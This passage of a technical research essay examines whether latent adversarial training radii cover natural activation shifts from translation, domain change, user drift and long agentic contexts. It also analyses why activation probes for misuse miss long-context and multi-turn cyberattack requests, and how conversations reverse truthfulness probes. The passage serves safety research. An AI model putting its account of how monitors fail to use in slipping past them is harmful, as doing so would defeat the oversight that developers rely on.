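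The same paper checks its own edits, which have a length of 60, or about 14% of the activation's length. After the edit, 94.2% of the numbers in the activation were within three standard deviations of their usual average, and the paper concludes that the edited activation is still in-distribution. But if each number normally followed a bell curve, 99.7% would be in that range, so about 20 times as many as usual were outside it. Checking each number separately also misses unusual combinations.

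The first token causes a different problem. Llama models normally begin every text with the same marker, which has a very large activation. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, its length is about 593, roughly 14 times the typical length for later tokens, and in Llama-3.1-8B the ratio peaks at 310 at layer 2, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026). No earlier token can influence the marker, so its activation is the same in every text and cancels out when one text's activations are subtracted from another's token by token.

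Averaging over tokens does not remove the marker's effect. Suppose that the marker's activation has a length of 310 and every other token's has a length of 1. In the average over a 20-token text, the marker contributes 15.5 and the other 19 tokens together contribute at most 0.95. Any two such texts would then have a cosine similarity above 0.99, regardless of their content. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) In a 40-token text, the marker contributes only 7.75, so the averages for a 20-token text and a 40-token text could be almost 8 apart just because one text has more tokens.

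This can reverse a result. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* compares how much activations change from layer to layer in different models. At first, Gemma-3-12B was on the opposite side of the reference value from the other models. It moved to their side when the analysis left out the opening marker, rescaled every token's activation vector to the same length, or removed the direction in which activations varied most.

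A few of the numbers in an activation are often much larger than the rest, and L2 distance squares the difference in each number. If one number has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 0.05, that one number accounts for 71% of the average squared distance. Whitened distance corrects for this by rescaling directions so that activations vary equally along each, but it is not in the same units as an ordinary L2 radius.

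Activations at a layer also share a common direction. *understanding counterbalancing subtractions*, a post based on experiments with GPT-2 models, points out that the average activation is quite large at every layer. This shared part cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, so it doesn't affect L2 distances, but it does affect cosine similarity. If every activation has a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other, then two unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Relative radii are misleading in the same way. A radius of 0.32 is only 10% of the length of these activations, but it is 32% of the length of the part that differs between texts.

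### An example at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B

He and colleagues trained their Llama-3.1-8B classifier with a radius of 1.0 at layer 4. For two activations of lengths r and r′ with cosine similarity c, the distance is given by

$$\|h-h'\|_2^2=(r-r')^2+2rr'(1-c),$$

which comes to r√(2(1−c)) if the lengths are equal. A radius of a tenth of r therefore covers only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995, an angle of less than six degrees. A radius of 1.0 covers a pair at 0.9 only if r is at most about 2.24.

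| Activation length r | Distance at c = 0.99 | Distance at c = 0.9 | Distance at c = 0.5 | Lowest c covered by a radius of 1.0 | Lowest c covered by 0.22 (1.0 spread evenly over 20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.79 | 4.00 | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 2.68 | 6.00 | 0.986 | 0.9993 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 10.00 | 0.995 | 0.9998 |

The average activation in Llama-3.1-8B has a length of about 5.9 after layer 7. Assuming length grows by 9.5% per layer, the estimated length at layer 4 is roughly 4.5, though fine-tuning on film reviews may have changed it. Two activations of length 4.5 are within a radius of 1.0 of each other if their cosine similarity is at least 0.975. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, they are 2.0 apart.

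Differences in length also take up part of the radius. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports last-token lengths in Llama-3.1-8B over 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. The standard deviation was 7 to 13% of the average length in the earlier layers and 2 to 8% in the later layers. If lengths follow a bell curve around 4.5, two random activations in the earlier layers differ in length by about 0.4 to 0.7 on average. That is between a third and two thirds of the radius, even if both activations point in the same direction.

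Activation lengths vary more in other models. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the length of the last token's activation three quarters of the way through several models, on ten collections of text ranging from news to computer code. The standard deviation was 5 to 13% of the average for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but 17 to 88% for Gemma-2-9B. They attribute the difference to where Gemma rescales its activations. If the standard deviation is 50% of the average, about nine in ten random pairs of activations differ in length by more than a tenth of the average, so a radius of that size would fail to cover them even if they pointed in the same direction.

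Some of this variation may be harmless. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. The classifiers did about as well when every activation was rescaled to the same length, and close to chance when given only the length. However, when Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations strongly towards a concept, making them 20% longer improved the models' predictions of ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8. Length therefore has some influence on behaviour, so the two terms of the distance formula are worth reporting separately.

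Merzouk and colleagues used a larger radius, 6.0, at several layers, including layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model above. If activations there have a length of about 6.5 and the limit applies to each token, the ball around an activation reaches almost to the zero vector. It contains any activation of the same length whose cosine similarity to the original is above about 0.57. Given a strong shared direction, the ball could contain the activations of most ordinary text, including harmless requests.

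The same 6.0 is a much tighter limit deeper in the model. If activations grow by 9.5% per layer, they would have a length of about 28 at layer 24, and two of them would be within 6.0 of each other only if their cosine similarity were above 0.976. If the limit applies to a whole prompt of 100 tokens, an edit spread evenly across the tokens can move each one by only 0.6, which is small even at layer 8.

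### How many balls it takes to cover ordinary text

A radius too small to cover typical pairs of activations could still work with enough training texts, since each new activation needs only one close neighbour. The number of texts needed depends on how many dimensions the activations vary in. The volume of a k-dimensional ball is proportional to the k-th power of its radius, so covering a ball of radius R with balls of radius ε takes at least (R/ε)^k balls. Even if R is only twice ε, this minimum is 1,024 balls in ten dimensions, about a million in 20, and about 10^1,233 in 4,096.

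Activations don't spread out evenly in all 4,096 dimensions. The relevant number is their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which they can vary locally. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, even if it winds through a space of many dimensions. For N training texts, the bound says that coverage is possible only if

$$k\le\frac{\log N}{\log(R/\epsilon)} .$$

He and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on up to 20,000 texts. With one ball per text, 20,000 balls could fill a region twice as wide as each ball in at most 14 dimensions, or a region 4.5 times as wide in at most six. A trillion texts would raise these limits to 39 and 18 dimensions.

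It would be useful to compare these limits with an intrinsic dimension measured at layer 4 on the same texts. Kumar and colleagues' arithmetic problems offer only a rough sense of scale. For each quantity, such as a digit of the answer, they typically found about nine directions that separate its values. The intrinsic dimension could be lower than nine, because the values of one quantity can lie along a single curve that winds through all nine directions. But these activations came from one token in a fixed prompt format, in problems with two-digit numbers. Film reviews differ in subject, opinion, tone, grammar and much else, so I think an intrinsic dimension above 14 is probably the safer assumption for planning a test.

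The bound assumes that deployment could reach every part of the region, but real activations may cluster in a small part of it. If R is smaller than ε, one ball is enough, which might be true for a radius of 6.0 at layer 8. A direction in which activations vary by much less than ε adds almost nothing to the count by itself, but thousands of such directions add up. For example, if each of 4,096 numbers varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, two activations are typically 4.5 apart. A model that behaves well in many scattered balls may also behave equally well in the gaps between them.

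### Comparing whole texts

So far the measures have compared one token with one token, but the later layers read all of them. For a limit on each token, the coverage claim requires a single training text xᵢ such that

$$\|h_t(x')-h_t(x_i)\|_2\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every token } t .$$

A text can be unlike every training text even if each of its tokens has a close neighbour in one of them. In a model like Llama, where a token's embedding doesn't depend on its position, the embedding of any token that occurs in the training texts has a nearest-neighbour distance of exactly zero. A new text made entirely of such tokens would therefore pass a token-by-token test on embeddings, even if its meaning were far from that of any training text.

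The formula also requires the two texts to have the same number of tokens. The adversary can move activations but cannot add or remove tokens, so the ball around a 120-token prompt contains no 121-token prompt. Nobody expects a model to fail just because a prompt is one token longer, but a researcher still has to choose a way to compare texts of different lengths.

Fu and Barez avoided the problem by using only the last token, which is reasonable for predicting the quality of an answer but leaves out too much for measuring coverage. He et al. proved a related result about defences that correct only the last token's activation at one layer. At the next layer, attention adds in information from the earlier tokens, so the last token's attention output changes by at least the size of their combined, weighted changes, minus two error terms. A small displacement at the last token of layer 4 therefore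 doesn't guarantee a small one at layer 5. Their experiments on Pythia-1.4B agree with this result, since the GCG attack succeeded 61% of the time when their lighter form of LAT corrected only the last token, compared with 26% when it corrected the last 20.

Averaging over tokens gives every text one vector, whatever its length. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) does this at all 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct to compare texts that express different emotions. For two texts with the same number of tokens, the distance between the averages is at most the largest displacement of any token. If the averages are 3 apart, at least one token has moved by 3 or more, so a per-token radius of 1.0 cannot cover that pair. Tokens may also move a long way in directions that cancel out, which leaves the averages close together.

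The same calculation gives a stricter test when the radius limits the combined displacement of all the tokens in a text. If the averages of two 100-token texts are 0.5 apart, the combined displacement is at least √100 × 0.5, or 5. This is too large for a radius of 2.0, though a radius of 6.0 might still cover the pair.

Token-by-token neighbours can also rule out coverage. If any token in a new text is more than ε from every token activation in the reference set, no training text can cover the new text under either kind of limit. This test works for texts of any length and needs no pairing, so it is a practical first check for a new domain or language. Even if a new text passes, there may be no single training text that is close to it at every token.

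## Displacement under new domains and new languages

Translation is the cleanest natural shift to study because it changes almost every token while keeping the content the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on dogs in front of grass has to classify a dog in a raincoat. Under semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats has to classify a fox.

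The coverage claim implies that the model will behave in the way that suited the training text, so it is useful mainly under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right response to a given input does not. Translation is usually a case of covariate shift, since the model should refuse a harmful request in Swahili just as it should in English. A new subject may not be, because it can raise questions that have no counterpart in training.

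### A roughly constant offset for each language

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) gives the standard account of how languages differ inside a model. They studied XLM-R, an older model that fills in hidden words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they recorded the activations of about 262,000 tokens, then computed their average and the directions in which they varied most.

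Projecting one language's activations onto another language's subspace made the model's predictions much worse. In the middle layers, shifting the second language's subspace to pass through the first language's average removed most of the damage. Languages therefore vary in similar directions around different averages. In layers 6 to 11, the remaining difference between two languages was equivalent, on average, to a rotation of less than five degrees.

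The offset also affects which language the model produces. Chang and colleagues shifted activations by the difference between two languages' average activations and projected them onto the target language's subspace. The share of predicted tokens in the target language rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%.

If the offset were exactly constant, every translation from language A to language B would move activations by the same vector, the difference between the averages m_A and m_B. In practice the movement varies between texts, and the two parts add up as

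$$\text{mean of }\|h_B(x)-h_A(x)\|_2^2=\|m_B-m_A\|_2^2+V,$$

where V is the average squared distance between each text's displacement and the average displacement. The mean shift is therefore a floor. If two languages' averages are 3 apart, the root-mean-square displacement of a translation is at least 3.

Several newer papers rely on the same idea. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes each language's average activation at every layer, subtracts the average over all languages, and uses the result to steer a model towards that language. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four English–Finnish models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Adding a language vector at every layer made these models continue English stories in Finnish almost as fluently as they continued Finnish ones.

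Measuring the offset does not require translations. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports that, in tests with English, Thai and Chinese, averages from about 7,000 unrelated questions per language worked about as well as averages from some 480 translated pairs. A researcher could therefore estimate the offset for a language with little translated text.

Languages share only approximately the same structure. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compares the differences between words' activations across 135 languages in the translation model NLLB-200. Subtracting one word's activation from another's in the same language cancels that language's offset. The difference between "fire" and "water" had a consistency score of 0.94. But word pairs that were further apart generally scored higher (correlation 0.84), so the score partly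 reflects distance.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that in four large models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the vectors for the same topic in different languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Two vectors of equal length at that similarity differ by 63% of their length. Translating a text from English to French therefore does more than add a constant to its activations, and V may be substantial.

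### How the gap changes with depth

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) gave LLaMA3-8B the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. They plotted the last token's activation along the two directions of greatest variation. The activations for different languages started in separate regions, moved together in the middle layers and separated again near the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

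They also identified neurons in the first 20 layers that move activations towards the shared region. A sentence's activations are normally more similar to those of its translation than to those of an unrelated sentence in the other language, but switching off 1,000 of these neurons, 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced the difference.

A newer study, *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026), seems to contradict the convergence. It used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In Llama 3.2 1B, 98 to 99% of the sentences were closest to their own language's average at layers 1, 8 and 16 of 16.

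Both results can be true. A plot of two directions may hide a separation along the others, and even a small offset is enough to identify a language reliably if content rarely varies in that direction. Martins and Dunn rescaled the activations at each layer before measuring cosine distances, so their figures cannot be converted to L2 lengths. They also found that natural sentences valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", usually lay between the two languages' clusters.

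In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) translated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. At each layer, they averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and compared the average with that for the English prompt. In Qwen-3-32B, similarity was high and stable from layer 6 to layer 55, then fell slightly. In BLOOM-7.1B, an older multilingual model, similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers but fell as low as 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi in the late layers.

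Cosine similarity does not measure how activations grow with depth. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, also measured L2 distances between averaged activations for translations, which increased steadily from layer to layer. They plot the distances without listing values, so we cannot calculate them as exact fractions of activation length.

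A fixed L2 radius therefore probably covers translations best soon after the representations of different languages converge, before activation norms have grown much. In Leino and Tiedemann's 24-layer models, similarity between languages rose quickly between layers 4 and 6. He and colleagues placed their adversary at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, which could be just before the languages converge. The best layer has to be found separately for each model.

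### Translations beside the training radii

If the two activations are equally long, the distance formula given earlier converts these similarities into distances as fractions of activation length. Unequal lengths can reduce the distance only slightly. At a similarity of 0.9, the distance is 45% of the first activation's length if the two are equally long, and at least 44% whatever the second activation's length.

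Only Elimadi gives radii as fractions, at 5 to 10% of the average embedding length. Dividing two other radii by the activation lengths estimated earlier for Llama models gives rough fractions, assuming that the limit applies to each token. The radius of 1.0 from He and colleagues is about 22% of the activation length at layer 4. The radius of 6.0 from Merzouk and colleagues is about 92% at layer 8 and 21% at layer 24.

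The percentages in the table are conversions from the published similarities, not figures from the papers.

| Source | Model and layers | Comparison with English | Cosine similarity | Distance as % of length | Within 10%? | Within 22%? | Within 92%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamo and colleagues | Qwen-3-32B, layers 6–55 | Spanish, French | About 0.99 | About 14 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tamo and colleagues | Qwen-3-32B, layers 6–55 | Arabic, Japanese | 0.95–0.97 | 24–32 | No | No | Yes |
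| Tamo and colleagues | Qwen-3-32B, layers 6–55 | Hindi | Just under 0.9 | Just over 45 | No | No | Yes |
| Tamo and colleagues | BLOOM-7.1B, middle layers | Five languages | 0.97–0.99 | 14–24 | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Tamo and colleagues | BLOOM-7.1B, late layers | Hindi, Arabic (lowest values) | 0.42, 0.36 | 108, 113 | No | No | No |
| Sakajo and colleagues | Gemma3 4B and Qwen3 8B, intermediate layers | Seven languages | About 0.9 | About 45 | No | No | Yes |

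On these figures, a radius of 10% of activation length is too small for any of the translations, and a radius of 22% covers only the closest translation. A radius of 92% covers everything except the late layers of BLOOM, but it may also include many unrelated texts. These comparisons assume that a fraction measured in one model applies to another. Nobody has trained these models with these radii.

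Averaging over tokens can make the percentages too high or too low. The average is usually shorter than a typical token's activation, so 45% of its length may be a smaller fraction of a token's length. But tokens can also move in directions that cancel out, so the average can hide some of their movement.

The opening token's very long activation also affects the conversion. Suppose it is 310 times as long as the others in each of two 100-token prompts, so it adds 3.1 token lengths to each average. If the other tokens add 0.7, in perpendicular directions for the two prompts, the cosine similarity is still 0.95. The conversion would give a distance of 32% of the average's length, although the averages are a full token length apart. If the opening token's activation were 14 times as long as the others, the similarity would be only 0.04. The table's figures for Qwen and Gemma are therefore hard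 to trust without checking the opening token.

Results for rare languages also suggest that similar averages reveal little about how well a model understands a text. Sakajo and colleagues compared 997 English sentences with translations into seven languages, including Guarani and Jinghpaw. When translating into English, Qwen3 8B scored 36.9 for German and 3.6 for Jinghpaw on BLEU, a measure of translation quality out of 100. Yet both languages had a similarity to English of about 0.9. In Olmo3 7B, which was trained mainly on English, however, rare languages had lower similarities.

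The other measure links the tokens of each text into a tree by how close their activations are, then counts the edits needed to turn one language's tree into another's. Shifting all of a text's activations by the same offset doesn't change its tree, because the distances between tokens stay the same. In the multilingual models, the trees for rare languages differed more from the English trees than those for German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian did. Token counts may explain part of this difference, since text in rare languages splits into more tokens and a longer text needs extra insertions.

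### Is a translation closer than an unrelated prompt?

If a translation lies closer to the original than an unrelated English prompt does, a radius could cover the change of language without covering everything else. Martins and Dunn interpret their result as evidence that language organises activations more than content does. But they measured distances to each language's average, which cannot show whether a translation is closer to its original than an unrelated English prompt is.

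Suppose each sentence's content moves its activation 1 unit from its language's average, in the same direction as its translation's and at right angles to every other sentence's. Suppose also that the two languages' averages are 0.5 apart, in a direction at right angles to the content. Every sentence is then 1 from its own language's average and 1.12 from the other's, so the nearest-average test separates the languages perfectly. Yet each sentence is only 0.5 from its translation and 1.41 from any other sentence in its own language, because content accounts for most of the distance.

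*Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) defines a more suitable comparison, dividing the average cosine similarity between translations by the average similarity between different texts in the same language. Because activations share a common direction, this ratio can understate how much closer translations are. If translations have a similarity of 0.95 and different texts 0.93, the ratio is only 1.02, though the translations are about 15% closer in L2 distance. Reporting the two distances would be more useful.

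As a related control, Leino and Tiedemann compared 2,000 Finnish sentences with their English translations, and each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones. The translations were more similar than the random pairs, but in both cases similarity rose in the early layers and fell near the end, so high similarity depends partly on the layer. Translations were more similar even in an untrained model, which Leino and Tiedemann suggest could be due to tokens the two languages share, such as names. Every random pair also includes the language offset, because it compares a Finnish sentence with an English one.

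For each sentence, Tezuka and Inoue found the five closest sentences in English and the five closest in the other language, then checked how many had the same meanings. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. This is good evidence that languages arrange content in similar ways, but it cannot show whether a translation lies within a given radius of the original, because adding a constant vector of any size to every activation in the other language would leave the neighbours unchanged.

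Unrelated prompts are also too easy a comparison for safety training. A ball around a harmful request must leave out similar harmless requests, which are probably much closer to the harmful request than unrelated prompts are. A useful measurement would compare, in a model trained with LAT, the distances from the harmful request to its translation, to a similar harmless request and to an unrelated request.

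### A change of subject compared with a change of language

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compares language and domain shifts in the same experiment. Its language shift is between 772 English questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and their Arabic translations. Its domain shift is between those translations and HalluScore, a set of 827 Arabic questions that adds subjects such as Arab culture, religion and mathematical reasoning.

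The experiment records activations, but it compares successive layers within one response. For each generated token, it takes the activation at every second layer and computes the cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance between each selected layer and the next. It trains a small classifier on these values and on features of the model's attention and confidence to detect false answers. None of these values measures how far an Arabic activation lies from an English one, so they cannot be converted to a fraction of a radius.

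Alansari and colleagues tested whether detectors still work after a shift, using six models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. They scored each detector by how often it ranks a false answer above a correct one, where 50% is chance. The scores compared below are averages over the six models.

| Shift | Detector trained on | Tested on | Score | Score when trained on the test set's own kind of data |
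|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 62.6% | 74.5% |
| Language | Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 58.4% | 71.9% |
| Domain | Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 69.9% | 68.1% |
| Domain | HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 67.6% | 74.5% |

Changing the language lowered detector scores by about 13 points on average, and changing the domain lowered them by about 3. The true gap between the two effects may be larger, because Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features separately in each language for the language tests, which removes differences in their average and spread. Results varied widely between models. Detectors for the Arabic-focused SILMA-9B fell below chance when the language changed, while Phi-4-mini's English-trained detector scored 78% on Arabic, slightly above the one trained on Arabic. The two question sets have much in common, so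 a larger change of domain, such as from trivia to legal contracts, might lower scores more.

In the plotted example responses, the Wasserstein distances between layers depended mainly on the model and changed little with language or domain. The activations themselves could still have shifted far from one language or domain to another. If a language added the same vector at every layer, that vector would cancel when one layer's activation was subtracted from the next, however long it was.

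### Changes in who uses a model

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), Seegmiller and Preum introduced a framework called LENS and used it to study real changes in users' requests in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They defined shift as a measurable difference between the prompts a model was fine-tuned on and those it receives later. They divided the prompts by time, location and type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote), which gave 192 pairs of training and test populations.

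Researchers fine-tuned three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B, on 27 training sets each, producing 81 models, and tested them on 57,600 prompts. For each test, GPT-4o judged whether the model being tested or a reference model trained on prompts from the test population gave the better answer.

LENS averages the model's final-layer activations over each prompt's tokens. It then computes a MAUVE score for two populations of prompts by sorting the averages into clusters and comparing how often each population falls into each cluster. A score near 1 means that the populations overlap almost completely.

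| Change | Average MAUVE | Shifted model's answer judged worse | Shifted model's answer judged better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |

A MAUVE score cannot be converted to a distance, because two populations in separate clusters score low whether the clusters are 0.1 or 100 apart. The final layer is also a poor place to test LAT, since adversaries usually edit earlier layers. The scores do establish that ordinary changes in users can move prompts into largely different regions of activation space.

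Overlap did not predict the damage well either. User groups overlapped more than time periods did, but the shifted models lost to their reference models about twice as often. One possible reason is that frequent users send many versions of the same template. A reference model trained on such prompts would have seen prompts almost identical to those in the test, so a shifted model could lose to it without failing at the task.

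The shift between locations may partly be a shift between languages. Seegmiller and Preum kept only prompts classified as English, but one of their examples from Paris is in French. A score of 0.05 therefore cannot be attributed to subject matter or culture alone.

They also name average minimum distance, which is based on the smallest distances between two sets of activations and would be easier to compare with a radius. It would be an average version of the nearest-neighbour distance if it were computed in L2 length at an edited layer, with the training texts as one set.

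### Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance

The same distances can be used to detect unfamiliar text. A simple detector stores the activations of familiar texts, measures the distance from each new text's activations to the nearest stored ones, and flags the text if that distance exceeds a threshold. The operator might set the threshold so that 95% of new texts of the familiar kind pass.

Success at this task is weak evidence of how large a shift is. In the earlier example, where new film reviews were at a distance of 3 and legal documents at 3.2, a detector could separate the two perfectly if distances varied little within each group. Likewise, Martins and Dunn trained classifiers that could identify more than 200 languages from activations throughout Llama 3.2 1B, but the classifiers' accuracy does not measure how far apart the activations for different languages are.

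The detector can accept a text that is outside the ball and flag one that is inside it. With a radius of 1, the film reviews above are also outside, but the detector accepts them. With a radius of 6, the legal documents are inside, but the detector flags them.

An operator would need a second threshold to check whether the training guarantee could apply. This threshold would equal the radius and be compared with each token's L2 distance at a layer the adversary edited.

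## Displacement in long contexts, long conversations and agentic work

A change of language or subject usually affects a prompt from its first line. Long conversations and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, change the input gradually. The opening request may look just like the training data. Fifty steps later, the context may also contain thousands of lines of program output and everything the model has written, and activations that started inside the ball may have left it.

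An agent's input can be 50 times as long as Duddu and He's longest training texts. Strictly, no ball covers such an input, because the training text would need to have the same number of tokens. It is still useful to know whether the activations at important tokens, such as the last one before each reply, stay close to activations from training.

### How earlier text moves an activation

A transformer builds each token's activation from that token's embedding and from what attention brings in from earlier tokens, so it has no single running state that drifts from one token to the next. Each of the several attention heads in a layer takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the text so far.

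Suppose a tool returns a long error message that takes 30% of an attention head's weight. If the older tokens keep their relative weights, the head's output moves by 30% of the distance between the older tokens' average vector and the message's. The message also puts more tokens between the older text and the current token, which changes the weights because attention usually depends on how far apart two tokens are.

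Each of the model's replies becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small change of tone can make a larger one more likely. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that activations correlate strongly with recent context and that their statistics change over the course of a text. A reference set taken from the openings of conversations may therefore represent later turns poorly.

How much these changes add up depends on their directions. Suppose each step moves the activation before a reply by 0.1. After 100 steps, the total displacement is 10 if every move is in the same direction and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. If each step partly reverses the previous one, the total may stay small however long the task lasts.

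### Position and length

Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, tried to isolate the effect of position by giving Llama-4 Scout a block of 2,048 tokens repeated 64 times. For each copy, they compared the activation of the last token before the end marker with its counterpart in the first copy. The activations became less similar with each layer, but similarity did not fall steadily as the copies got further apart. The ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, but their order and probabilities varied.

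Huber and colleagues attribute the divergence to rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position. However, these rotations affect attention only through the distance between two tokens, and distances within a copy are the same in every copy. If the copies could not attend to one another, their activations should match apart from rounding errors, unless another part of the model uses absolute position. The divergence may come partly from accumulated context, since later copies had more text to attend to if they could attend to earlier ones. Huber and colleagues show the similarities only in plots, which don't give a displacement to compare with a radius.

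*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the background text in reasoning questions from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and measured how much of an activation's squared length came from its largest numbers. Longer contexts concentrated the activation in fewer numbers in the final layers, but made little difference in the middle layers.

LAT usually edits layers before the last few, but the stability of the middle layers is less encouraging than it looks because the score doesn't measure how far an activation moves. If the large values moved to a completely different set of positions in the vector, the score could stay the same while the activation ended up at right angles to where it began, at a distance of 141% of its length. An activation could also double in length without changing the score.

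### Reversals during a conversation

A conversation can also change what a direction in activation space represents. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the answer token. They trained a linear classifier on these activations to separate factual answers from false ones.

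In a warm-up experiment, a user told the model that it was opposite day and it should answer every question wrongly. Within a few turns, a classifier for factual answers scored false answers above true ones, and a classifier for ethical answers reversed too. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced this result in Qwen3 14B. Such a classifier might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data for the main experiments.

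Lampinen and colleagues replayed one conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which it made claims about chakras and finally described itself as a god. The new classifier's scores still reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, but stayed roughly stable for general science questions. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

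Replaying another model's replies produced much the same reversals as conversations the model had written itself. When the script had two copies of a model argue about consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with the side being argued. Science-fiction stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the scores changed little in the 4-billion-parameter model.

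Scaling the activations for both answers by the same factor changes the size of the gap between their scores but not its sign, so it cannot cause a reversal. When a reversal occurs, the line from the false answer's activation to the true answer's must have turned relative to the classifier's direction.

How far the activations moved is another matter. Let w be the classifier's weight vector, and let m and m′ be the true answer's lead over the false one before and after the conversation. If the two answers' activations move by d₁ and d₂, then

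$$d_1+d_2\;\ge\;\frac{m-m'}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Suppose the true answer starts 2 units ahead of the other answer along the classifier's direction and ends 2 units behind. The distances the two activations moved must then add up to at least 4, so at least one moved by 2 or more, which would put it outside a per-token radius of 1.0 around its starting point. This is only a minimum, because any movement the two answers share cancels out. Lampinen and colleagues report the leads without the length of w, so even this minimum can't be calculated from their results.

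Their recordings include the same question and answer with and without a preceding conversation, so the L2 distance between the two activations would be a direct, paired measurement of displacement.

### Probes that miss long attacks

Developers also use probes, which are classifiers on activations, to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on much longer prompts. They made these by combining requests with whole code repositories, and the ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

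| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
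| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window counts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe with ten-token windows did almost as well after training only on short prompts. Neither change did much to improve detection of attacks spread over several turns. The linear probe with a moving average caught most of those attacks, but it also wrongly flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

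A probe can fail like this even if no activation moves. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. In a 120-token prompt, the average is +4. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.999, although each harmful token still scores +5.

Much of the failure seems to have come from averaging. The two linear probes learn their weights in the same way, but one averages the scores over the whole prompt and the other takes the highest moving average. The first missed 99.1% of long-context attacks and the second missed 1.7%, so the harmful tokens must still have scored highly.

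A longer prompt gives the probe more chances to be wrong, so the extra false alarms do not prove displacement either. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt with 900,000 windows would cause at least one 59% of the time.

A probe that still works is also weak evidence that activations stayed close. A linear probe's score depends only on the activation's component along one direction, so an activation can move 50 units perpendicular to that direction without changing the score, while a move of 0.5 along it may change the classification.

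### The argument that drift settles

If displacement stops growing after a few turns, a developer could in principle choose a radius to contain it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in long conversations does settle. They measure the divergence D_t between the next-token probabilities of the model under test and those of GPT-4.1, which acts as a reference because it stays close to the user's goal. They describe its change from one turn to the next as

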